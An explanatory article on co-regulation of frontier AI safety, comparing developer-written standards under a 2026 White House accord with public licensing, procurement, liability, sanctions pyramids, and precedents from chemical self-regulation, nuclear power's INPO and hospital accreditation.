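# Co-regulation of AI safety: developers' technical standards and public control of licences, funding and law

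## What is co-regulation of AI safety?

In co-regulation, private parties write or apply the rules for an activity, and a public authority approves, supervises or enforces them. In AI safety, the private parties are mainly the companies that build the most capable models, along with auditors and professional bodies. They settle technical questions, such as which tests a model must go through and what counts as a bad result. Legislatures, agencies and courts still decide who may operate, who gets public money and what the law requires. In self-regulation, an industry or a single firm writes, applies and enforces the rules without the involvement of a public authority.

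A meeting in Washington on 3 December 2026 shows how much co-regulation depends on the public part. Members of the Trump administration's AI task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. All six companies are parties to a voluntary safety accord that President Trump signed with the industry in September. According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), they committed to have "minimum internal standards" for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Internal controls are the checks a company runs on its own models, for instance to make sure that a model does not access computer systems it shouldn't.

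Nobody in government has the job of judging whether those standards are good enough. Even the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), a commentary broadly in favour of the accord, leaves open which agency or document would decide whether controls are "robust" (the accord's word). In November the administration had still not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The December statement added dates. Each company will also hire an external auditor of its own choosing. Whether this is co-regulation, or self-regulation under an accord signed by a president, depends on who does which job.

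### Four tasks

The word "regulation" often covers four jobs. The first is writing the technical safety standard, a written specification of what a developer must test, measure or build for a system to count as acceptably safe. For a model that might help with biological weapons, the standard could specify which questions testers ask it, whether they switch off its refusals first, and what result should delay its release. The second job is checking whether the developer met the standard. The third, which is only sometimes needed, is permitting the activity before it starts. The fourth is having the power to penalise a developer that falls short.

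| Task | Self-regulation | Co-regulation | Direct state regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | The firm or its trade body | Firms, a professional body or a standards organisation; a public authority approves the text or sets the outcome it must achieve | A public agency |
| Checking compliance | The firm, or an auditor of its choice | An auditor or industry body under public supervision, sometimes the agency itself | Government inspectors |
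| Permitting the activity | The firm decides for itself | A public authority, if the law requires permission at all | A public authority |
| Punishing breaches | The trade body, through expulsion or bad publicity | A public authority, or an industry body whose decisions it can review | The agency and the courts |

The middle column includes a wide range of arrangements. In 1988 the regulation scholar Joseph Rees distinguished voluntary self-regulation from mandated self-regulation, where the state orders an industry to police itself. He added a mixed form in which industry either makes or enforces the rules and government does the other. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on how agencies should work, defined a narrower version in 1994 called "audited self-regulation". The government delegates authority to a private self-regulatory organisation,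 an industry-funded body with power over its members, and keeps the powers to supervise it, review its decisions and enforce the rules independently. The usual example is FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Delegation of that kind is only one route to co-regulation. Hadfield and Freedman give the example of fire safety in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. A private association, the NFPA, writes the fire codes, and the codes have force because state fire marshals adopt them into law. Public officials, not the association, handle licensing and punishment.

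The border with self-regulation is harder to draw, because a government agency is often in the background even when an industry formally regulates itself. Duball classed the White House accord as a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, might be able to punish a company that breaks its commitments, because the companies made them in public. If so, the bottom row of the table would include a public authority, but the top row still would not, since a company that writes a weak standard and follows it has broken no promise. On the present evidence, the accord is closer to self-regulation than to co-regulation.

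### Licences, money and legal terms

A public authority can let others write the technical standards and still give them practical effect through licensing, funding and the terms of the law.

Licensing means that nobody may do something, such as release a model, until a public authority permits it. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper on the most capable models, includes licensing among the options for getting developers to comply, along with enforcement powers for a supervisory authority. A power to halt releases is weaker, because release is lawful unless the authority intervenes. If the authority is slow, a company that needs a licence has to wait, whereas under a halting power the model may be released before officials decide. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for a halting power over catastrophically risky models in a roadmap that Lau, Frame and colleagues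 (2026) describe in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

The licence can also go to somebody other than the developer. Hadfield and Freedman want governments to license private "independent verification organisations", which would design and run the tests on developers' models. The government would define the outcomes that matter, on biological risk or child safety for example, and could withdraw a verifier's licence if its methods went out of date or it lost its independence. A developer would not necessarily need a permit of its own, though a government could make verification a condition of entering its market. (Freedman runs Fathom, the organisation that published the essay, so this is an advocate's design.)

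Public bodies can make funding conditional on meeting a safety standard. A research funder can refuse grants to a laboratory that ignores the standard, a public health insurer can reimburse only providers that meet it, and a ministry can buy only from suppliers that do. Purchasing is the most direct of these channels for AI companies, because they sell software to governments. There are early signs of the technical groundwork for this. In March 2026 the US government's AI testing centre teamed up with the General Services Administration, which does much of the federal government's buying, on approaches to evaluating AI systems, as Edwards (2026) notes in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. However, developers that don't need a government contract can ignore its conditions.

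Legal terms apply to developers whether or not they want anything from the state. They include liability, which settles who pays when a system causes harm, duties to report, and safe harbours, which protect a developer from some legal liability if it meets a stated condition. Much of the liability law already exists. US tort law requires reasonable care, and people are suing AI developers over chatbots that, they claim, contributed to self-harm. Courts have no settled idea of what reasonable care looks like for a large AI model, and a technical standard could provide one. Hadfield and Freedman report that a bill in Ohio would make this connection explicit. A developer that submitted to verification by a licensed organisation would gain a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which means that the court would assume the developer had been careful unless the other side proved otherwise.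 This is a mild safe harbour, and stronger ones rule out certain claims altogether.

The White House accord has nothing comparable. The Cato Institute points out that a company that passes an audit cannot tell whether passing protects it from legal action, or whether a failure would bring a fine or something closer to a ban from the market. This is a problem for both the companies and the standard, since a firm has less reason to pay for a demanding audit if passing earns no legal protection.

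*Frontier AI Regulation* treats registration and reporting as a separate building block, because a regulator cannot tell whether a standard is working unless it knows what developers are doing. An authority could collect these reports for years before it licensed or punished anyone.

Hadfield and Freedman argue that clear rules on who is liable must come first, because without them insurers cannot price AI risk and procurement rules cannot make purchases depend on compliance. This is convincing for insurers, who need some idea of what their customers might have to pay. But the claim about procurement seems too strong, because a ministry can require a test report in a contract without any change to tort law.

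### Models, developers and the bodies around them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* instead defines the term by danger, as a highly capable foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many uses) whose capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety. The two definitions mostly agree for a new model but diverge as it ages. A two-year-old model is no longer among the most capable, but it can still help with any harm it could help with at release. Legislators have to decide which models a law covers, and each law defines them differently.

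The developer is the company that trains the model, as distinct from businesses that build products on it. Large developers generally publish a safety framework, a document setting out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. A safety framework is a kind of technical standard, but the company bound by it can also rewrite it.

Outsiders can check a developer's model or its safety controls. In a pre-release review, an outside body tests the model before the developer makes it widely available. In an audit, an auditor checks the developer's safety controls and reports on whether they work. Under the White House accord, as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, the outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether controls and monitoring "are operating as intended" by the company. A developer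 could pass such an audit and still have a model that would alarm an outside tester, because controls can work as designed and still be too weak.

Four bodies come up repeatedly in this field. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models by voluntary agreement with their developers and helps industry to develop voluntary standards. It was originally the US AI Safety Institute, as SSTI, an organisation that follows US innovation policy, noted when the name first changed. It was renamed again after the administration adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, and its current name is the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models and researches their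 risks. The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association with no public powers that leading developers founded in 2023 to develop and share safety practices.

### Where the knowledge sits

Co-regulation divides labour between developers and government because, as Hadfield and Freedman observe, the people who understand the technology best are overwhelmingly the people who build and sell it. Much of what they know is proprietary, and their development cycles take weeks or months while regulators take years. An agency writing a detailed standard alone would probably get parts of it wrong, and the rest might be out of date by the time it came into force. Hadfield and Freedman call this the technical deficit. They contrast it with a democratic deficit, which arises because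 companies decide every day which risks to accept on behalf of people who never had a say, though their expertise does not entitle them to do that. Letting companies write the standard helps with the first deficit but worsens the second, because the companies that must follow the rules then decide how strict they are.

Public testers have some technical expertise. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that the public had not yet seen. On 24 November, NIST asked for public comment on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about how to evaluate uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Government staff can therefore write some of the technical text, at least the part about measurement.

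But they do it on terms that the companies largely control. The testing agreements are voluntary, and developers supply the models, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the models are capable of. Without that cooperation, evaluators would learn much less. They also have little time. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that directed officials to develop a framework for government access to new models for up to thirty days before release. Thirty days with a nearly finished model gives little insight into how the company trained it or monitored it during development, and a standard for internal controls has to cover those earlier stages.

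Limited funding widens the gap. According to the Associated Press report, the US centre has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in early November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The draft on uplift, published two weeks later, deals with method. It does not replace the reports on how particular models performed, whose disappearance members of Congress had been asking about since August.

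Knowledge is also uneven within the industry. The companies behind the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. They have the most experience of frontier models, so they are the natural choice to write the standards. But they are also established companies that compete with anyone who enters the market later, and the Cato Institute objects that smaller developers are left out of the discussions that shape future rules. A standard that suits a company with thousands of engineers may be too demanding for one with fifty. A newcomer may also ignore the standard, because a company that never signed the accord has no say over the text and no duty under it to comply.

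## Why would a government let developers write the technical rules?

Governments have reasons to let established developers write technical standards, mainly that developers know more, although the standards may suit competitors badly and the public has no say in them. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) argues that when the people who know most about a risk decide how to control it, their measures may cost less and achieve more than government rules. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* adds that some risks arise inside an organisation, where an outside rule-writer can't easily see them. Chemical accidents often come from several things interacting within a plant, and firms with the same regulators and competitors can have very different environmental records depending on how they are run. Something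 similar is probably true of AI companies, where a lot depends on what access a model has and who responds when it misbehaves.

Speed is another reason. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, the US workplace safety agency took until 1992 to issue a rule on managing dangerous chemical processes. The American chemical industry had its own programme, Responsible Care, by October 1989, though even that took about five years. A single AI developer can revise its safety framework far faster, but it can also weaken it just as fast.

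Firms may also comply more readily with rules they wrote, because their managers are more likely to find those rules reasonable. Coglianese and Lazer list this as a potential advantage, along with easing the burden on regulators who have few inspectors. But managers might find a rule reasonable because it requires little of them.

The pollution code of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, told companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. A trade association needs a code that all its members can sign, and the members with the most to change have a reason to keep it vague.

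A common code can also make it harder to tell good firms from bad ones. King and Lenox describe membership as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a firm can point to the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice. The same could happen with AI if courts treated an industry standard as the measure of reasonable care. A trade association can also leave out smaller competitors and the people at risk when it writes a code, whereas a US agency that writes a rule must normally publish a draft and take comments from anyone.

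### Enforced self-regulation and the sanctions pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed enforced self-regulation, a way to use firms' knowledge without trusting their motives. Under this scheme, the state requires each firm to write rules fitted to its own operations. A public agency then approves the rules or sends them back to be strengthened. The firm's compliance staff do most of the daily checking, and the agency checks that those staff are independent and effective. Once the agency has approved the rules, breaking them is an offence.

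For a frontier developer, this would mean submitting its safety framework to an authority that could reject it, and getting approval to weaken it later. This would address a gap in the White House accord, which lets a company write a weak standard and then follow it faithfully. But the agency would have to judge a different rulebook for every firm, which is a serious burden in an industry with thousands of plants, though less so with a handful of frontier developers. And if every revision needs approval, the arrangement loses some of the speed that made private rule-writing attractive.

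Ayres and Braithwaite combined this with a pyramid of sanctions. The regulator starts at the base, by persuading the firm to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning, then imposes civil penalties, then seeks criminal ones, then suspends the firm's licence and finally, at the top, revokes it. A firm that starts to cooperate moves back down. The regulator can be friendly at first because the firm knows what may follow, so most cases should end near the base.

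They drew a second pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the base, enforced self-regulation above it and direct government rules at the top. An industry that regulates itself badly can expect the state to move up a level.

Both pyramids need a top that the regulator would really use. Revoking permission for a model that thousands of businesses depend on would hurt its customers as well as its developer, and a developer might reasonably bet that officials wouldn't do it. The middle levels matter for the same reason, since a regulator with only a small fine and a total ban will often find one too weak and the other too drastic. Escalation also takes time, so it works for a firm that keeps poor records but much less well for a model whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe. For that kind of risk, a regulator would have to start much higher up.

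### When should a rule cover management?

Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes. A technology-based rule prescribes what the firm does or which equipment it uses, such as a particular way of storing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A performance-based rule prescribes the result, such as a limit on how much a model may help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. A management-based rule applies to planning. The firm must analyse its own risks, then write and follow procedures to control them, but it chooses the methods.

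Food safety shows how this works. US meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does little to detect bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to use a system called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). A plant lists the hazards at each stage of processing and finds the points where it can control them. It sets a limit for each point, decides how often to check it and writes down what it will do if a reading goes over the limit. Inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples. HACCP is looser than enforced self-regulation because a plant can start without having its plan approved, but inspectors can later find the plan inadequate.

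A developer's safety framework has much the same structure as a HACCP plan, but it deals with dangerous capabilities instead of bacteria. The main difference is that the law requires a HACCP plan.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that a government should decide whether to use this approach based on whether the regulated firms differ a lot from one another and whether the regulator can measure the harm they cause.

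| | Harm is easy to measure | Harm is hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms are similar** | Technology or performance rules | Technology rules |
| **Firms differ widely** | Performance rules | Management rules |

A regulator can prescribe one method for all firms if they are alike, or set a limit and leave the method to the firms if the harm is measurable. Management rules are for cases where neither is true. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004), a progress report on research for the US Environmental Protection Agency, adds that cost favours management rules when other kinds of rule would require the agency to gather a great deal of information, or when nobody is sure how large the risk is.

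Frontier AI fits most of this description. Nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will contribute to a disaster, and estimates vary enormously. It is less clear whether developers differ enough from one another, since there are few of them and they train broadly similar models with similar methods. That suggests using technology rules for matters such as protecting model weights from theft, and management rules for dangerous capabilities, where the right test may change with every model.

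Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe the government as a "meta-regulator" that directs firms to regulate themselves and keeps the power to judge how well they do it. This is difficult to judge because "good management" is an ambiguous standard, and an inspector can check whether a plan exists far more easily than whether it is good.

### What would make a developer run the tests?

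Suppose a developer cares only about money and can save $20 million by skipping safety tests before a release. It will run the tests if the probability of being caught skipping them, multiplied by the loss it would then suffer, is greater than $20 million.

A $1 million fine, roughly the scale of the maximum penalties in US state laws on frontier models, is too small to deter a developer from skipping $20 million of testing. Even if the authority caught every offender, the developer would still be $19 million better off. If the authority instead blocked a release, at a loss of $100 million to the developer, testing would be cheaper whenever the chance of detection was above 20%, because the expected loss would then be more than $20 million.

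The authority may also have delegated some of its own work to developers, for example by letting those with a good record certify their own minor updates. If this saves a developer $30 million over several years, losing that power is an extra penalty.

| Consequence of being caught | Loss | Detection rate above which testing pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | $1 million | None is high enough |
| Fine and loss of delegated powers | $31 million | About 65% |
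| Blocked release | $100 million | 20% |
| Blocked release and loss of delegated powers | $130 million | About 15% |

Delegation therefore gives a weak authority something to take away, but the developer has to believe that the authority would do so. If the developer sees only a one-in-three chance of losing its powers, its expected loss falls to about $10 million. That loss and the fine together no longer deter it, even when detection is certain. An authority that lacks the staff to check the updates itself can hardly threaten credibly to take the work back.

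So far the example assumes that the authority always recognises a bad test. Suppose instead that it blocks only half of the developers that skipped proper testing and submitted something superficial, and also blocks 40% of those that tested properly. Skipping now has an expected cost of $50 million. Testing costs $20 million plus a 40% chance of losing $100 million, for an expected total of $60 million. The developer skips proper testing because it is cheaper.

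Deterrence depends on how much more often the authority blocks bad tests than good ones. If a blocked release costs a developer $100 million, the difference has to be at least 20 percentage points. A larger penalty can make up for a smaller difference, but at ten points it would have to exceed $200 million. If the authority can't tell good tests from bad, no penalty is large enough, because honest and dishonest developers face the same risk of being blocked.

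This is a strong argument for spending on technical staff before raising fines. Outside auditors could supply some of the missing skill, though field experiments suggest that auditors report more truthfully when the firm they check doesn't choose and pay them. Real developers also care about their reputation, possible lawsuits and in many cases safety itself, so some would test properly even without a penalty. A regulator can't assume that every company would, particularly when competitors are about to release.

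### Regulatory capture

An authority that can tell good tests from bad may still choose not to act. One reason is regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the firms it supervises. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often want regulation and get it in a form that benefits them, for example by keeping new competitors out. A rule can be worth millions to each firm and only a few dollars to each member of the public, so firms organise to influence the regulator and the public mostly doesn't.

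Industry can capture regulators without bribing them. Officials may hope for a job in the industry, or depend on firms for data and not want to lose it. They may also spend so much time with a company's engineers that they adopt the engineers' view of what is reasonable. Co-regulation increases this exposure. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that regulators and firms work together far more closely under management-based rules than under other kinds of regulation, because regulators have to step in at several stages. The dependence can be greater still in AI, because a government tester that relies on voluntary access has a reason not to annoy the company that grants it.

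Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the long relationships that allow a regulator and a firm to cooperate also make it easier for the firm to capture the regulator. They proposed tripartism, which brings in public interest groups as a third party. These groups would see what the regulator sees, take part in the negotiations and have the same right as the regulator to take a firm to court. Tripartism would be awkward to apply in full to AI, because some test results on biological weapons are dangerous to share. A small group of cleared outsiders might see them, but a small group is easier to capture.

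Capture is also hard to recognise, because a regulator at the base of the pyramid is supposed to be patient, and to an outsider patience can look just like capture. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help, as would fixed deadlines for moving up a level.

### Evidence from pollution control

The best evidence comes from American pollution control, because there are no comparable long-run studies of AI developers. Industrial plants have reported their toxic chemical releases since 1987, so researchers can compare what firms promised with what they did.

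King and Lenox studied Responsible Care when it had almost no means of enforcement. A board member of the trade association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association required all members to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices, but companies assessed their own progress each year and no outsider had to verify it. The association hadn't expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

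Economists expected this to lead to adverse selection, where bad performers join to hide among good ones, and moral hazard, where members stop making an effort because nobody is checking. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, since the whole industry shares the consequences when self-regulation fails. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems of this kind in the programme. Other scholars thought peer pressure, new values and shared know-how could work without formal penalties.

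To find out who was right, King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to comparable plants. The gap was small, about a twentieth of a standard deviation a year. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared firms only with themselves over time, though that comparison could draw only on firms that joined or left during the period. They also found that the annual rate of emission cuts rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after the programme began, and by about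 2 among members. The programme probably didn't make its members cleaner, and the evidence that it made them worse is weak.

Over the same decade the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Without the plant-level data, the association could have credited its code with the reduction.

For AI, the study gives reason to distrust any code that lets members grade themselves, but it is weaker evidence about how a very small group would behave. The White House accord has six companies, which can watch each other more closely than 160 can. King and Lenox note that the nuclear industry's more successful scheme had fewer members and a public regulator behind it. Their measure also poorly matches the worst AI risks. They used routine emissions because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a firm's performance, but with frontier models people worry most about rare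 disasters.

Responsible Care did tighten its rules. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. Coglianese and Nash later wrote that members had to have their whole management system externally verified. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King partly credits his research with Lenox for the change, citing a federal report. He also finds that effective programmes tend to have impartial checks on compliance and some outside threat to discipline members. These sources don't show how much the new checks reduced pollution, but they suggest that independent data can push an industry to tighten its own rules.

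Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 to study which US industrial plants improved after promising to police themselves. The plants were already subject to the Clean Air Act. They were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

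This result partly supports the pyramid, because close surveillance and an initially friendly approach seem to go together. It also weakens the case that self-regulation will reform the worst firms. The comparison with AI has a large gap, however, because the Clean Air Act gave inspectors legal limits to judge a plant by, while a developer that promises "robust" controls has no equivalent limit to exceed.

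Mandatory planning has the most encouraging results. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants in 14 states that introduced management-based rules on toxic chemicals in the 1990s with plants in states that did not. The rules required plants to review their chemical use and plan how to reduce pollution, but set no strict reduction targets. Stavins and Miller report that the analysis covered just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Those subject to the rules cut their toxic releases more than the others did and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

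A legal duty to plan can therefore change what firms do, even when they choose the content of the plan. The effect is less certain for AI, because a factory that examines its waste often finds ways to save money on materials, whereas a developer that examines its models may find reasons to delay a profitable release. Coglianese and Nash, who reviewed several studies of such strategies, think the results are too modest and unreliable for environmental protection to depend mainly on them. Their caution seems right for AI too, since its risks could be much worse than pollution.

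The pollution figures also miss some polluters, because a plant had to report only if it used more than a certain amount of a chemical. A plant that dropped just below the threshold disappeared from the data while still polluting. Stavins and Miller report that this may explain up to 40% of the apparent decline in toxic releases in Massachusetts. Laws on frontier models also have thresholds, often based on the computing power used in training, and a developer just below one could be missing from the records in the same way.

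## How do nuclear power, medicine, biology and finance divide the work?

In the United States, nuclear power, hospitals, genetic engineering and stockbroking have all relied for decades on private rules or local inspectors backed by a public authority. They divide the work differently, and the authority's leverage ranges from control of an operating licence to control of a research grant. The American chemical industry's code had almost no such backing, and there was no sign in the pollution data that it made members cleaner.

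### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's requirements was not enough, and recommended that the industry also set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, kept all its powers. According to an account the NRC published, the utilities helped write INPO's performance objectives and then committed to meeting them.

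GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, describes how the two bodies divide the work. The NRC sets the legal minimum, inspects plants and fines companies that break the rules. INPO sets objectives that go beyond that minimum but lets each utility decide how to meet them. At the time of the audit, INPO sent a team to each plant about every 17 months.

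INPO can't fine anyone or close a plant, so it relies on pressure from other utilities. They have good reason to apply it, because an accident at one plant can turn the public and the regulator against all of them. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to harsh but private peer reviews and the involvement of every nuclear utility's top executives. A plant manager will find it harder to ignore a critical report if the chief executive has also seen it.

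INPO keeps its evaluations confidential. Its officials told GAO that publication would make plant staff less candid, and that utilities worried about public criticism would go back to aiming for the legal minimum. The NRC's inspectors had to read the reports at the plant, but NRC policy told them not to take copies or use the reports as a basis for regulatory action. This separation protects the reviewers' access, but the public learns less about safety problems. Over two years the NRC dropped about 12 planned safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry. One concerned faulty settings on pressure-relief valves at three plants. The NRC would have published its notice, but INPO's went only to the industry.

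INPO also shares its evaluations with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a utility-sponsored company that insures utilities against property damage and the cost of replacing lost power. An insurer can charge more or refuse cover, so a bad evaluation could cost a utility money. The companies that insured plants against harm to the public didn't receive the reports.

### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the power and limits of peer pressure. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the plant's history in a confidential letter to a director of its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

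In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found clear evidence that the plant's performance was declining and told the chief executive. A year later they placed the plant in the lowest of INPO's five categories, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Managers reacted defensively. INPO raised the rating by one category after its next evaluation, in October 1986. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

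Those reports came from six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired in late 1986 to help make its control-room staff more professional. They first told management what they had seen, and when that achieved nothing, they told the NRC. Witnesses in the company's internal investigation described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights, and at least one said that everyone in the control room was asleep on one occasion.

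INPO had correctly identified weak management more than two years before the shutdown, but it couldn't make the company fix the problem, and it raised the plant's rating five months before the NRC closed it. The NRC did not do much better, since its officials warned the company several times in 1986 but left the reactors running. Since November 1984, the insurer NEIL had required the company to share INPO's evaluations with it, but Pate's chronology mentions no action by NEIL before the shutdown.

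The shutdown strengthened INPO's position. The company now needed the NRC's consent to restart, and Pate told its board that senior management, which had blamed the operators, was mainly at fault. He also asked the company to show his letter to the NRC, NEIL and the plant's co-owners. Yet as late as December 1987, the company had resisted letting INPO see the material from its internal investigation. The chief executive and the president both left in 1988, and the first reactor restarted in 1989.

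For AI, the case suggests that confidential peer review can find problems early, but that a company may not fix them until a public authority halts its operations. Any such scheme also seems to need a way for staff and contractors to report problems directly to the authority, because regular evaluations can miss problems in day-to-day work.

### Is nuclear self-policing working?

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal. A plant with fewer faults runs for longer, so the figure partly reflects safety, but it mainly measures how well utilities use their plants. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident, and nobody can cleanly separate the effect of those rules from INPO's. INPO's secrecy makes this harder, because outside researchers can't check whether plants with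 poor ratings later have more accidents.

People who wanted to copy INPO have stressed the government's role in it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a co-chair of the national commission investigating it told Reuters that a similar body for offshore drilling would need very strong backing from a regulator, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). The commission's final report, in the chapter *Changing Business as Usual*, concluded that drillers wouldn't reduce the risk of accidents enough without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone couldn't reduce it enough either.

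The balance in nuclear power is shifting towards the industry. On 25 March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with others already made or proposed, cut its routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) justifies the cut on the grounds that the industry's performance has improved and some inspections find little. Each plant will keep its two resident inspectors.

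A low number of findings is hard to interpret, since plants may keep good records partly because they expect inspectors. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026), an NRC employee said that inspectors had found significant safety problems that plants had missed, but didn't expect the cuts to cause a major accident. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, was more worried about political influence, because the White House can now review the agency's safety rules.

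Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, who had worked in the private sector, plans to apply principles from an INPO document on continuous improvement to the NRC itself. The document may well be useful, but INPO's founders built it to go beyond the regulator's requirements, which is harder to do if the two bodies grow alike or if the regulator does less because INPO exists. The NRC did less for this reason, on a small scale, in 1982. It had raised the number of special inspections of plant management to ten in 1981, then cut it to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work.

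### Hospitals and Medicare

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays only hospitals that meet its safety and quality conditions. A hospital can show this through an inspection by a state agency acting for the federal government, or through accreditation by a private organisation approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. The law treats a hospital with this accreditation as meeting the conditions, an arrangement officials call "deemed status".

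The largest accreditor is the Joint Commission, which medical and hospital associations founded in 1951. CMS sets the conditions, and the Joint Commission writes more detailed standards that must be at least as strict. Its surveyors visit hospitals unannounced, usually about every three years. When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it wrote the Joint Commission's role into the law, which left the government with little practical power to replace its main private inspector for more than 40 years. A 2008 law ended this arrangement, and the Joint Commission now has to apply to CMS for approval, as its competitors do.

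CMS checks accreditors by sending state inspectors to a sample of the hospitals they accredit. If the inspectors find serious problems, a hospital can lose its deemed status and come under state supervision until it fixes them. These inspections matter because hospitals choose and pay their accreditors, and state inspectors have found serious failings that accreditors missed.

The most severe penalty is to stop Medicare payments. Few hospitals could survive long without them, so the threat is powerful. But stopping payments would also hurt patients, and CMS seldom does it.

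### Do accredited hospitals do better?

In 2018 Harvard researchers published a comparison of the private and public routes in the BMJ, a medical journal. They studied more than 4.2 million Medicare patients at 4,400 hospitals between 2014 and 2017. Private organisations had accredited 3,337 of the hospitals, and state agencies had reviewed the other 1,063. The patients had come in for one of 15 common medical conditions or six common operations, and the researchers adjusted for how ill each patient was.

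Among patients with medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-reviewed ones. The difference did not meet the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance. Death rates after surgery were the same. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients (22.4% against 23.2%), while patients rated their experience slightly higher at state-reviewed hospitals. Commins (2018) reported in *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* that the researchers also found no advantage for the Joint Commission over less well-known accreditors.

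The study gives little reason to prefer accreditation to state inspection, but it is reasonably good evidence that the government can hand most of the work to private inspectors without patients doing measurably worse. It couldn't show what would happen without inspection, because both groups of hospitals were inspected and had to meet Medicare's conditions. Hospitals that use state inspectors also tend to be smaller and more rural, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of that difference.

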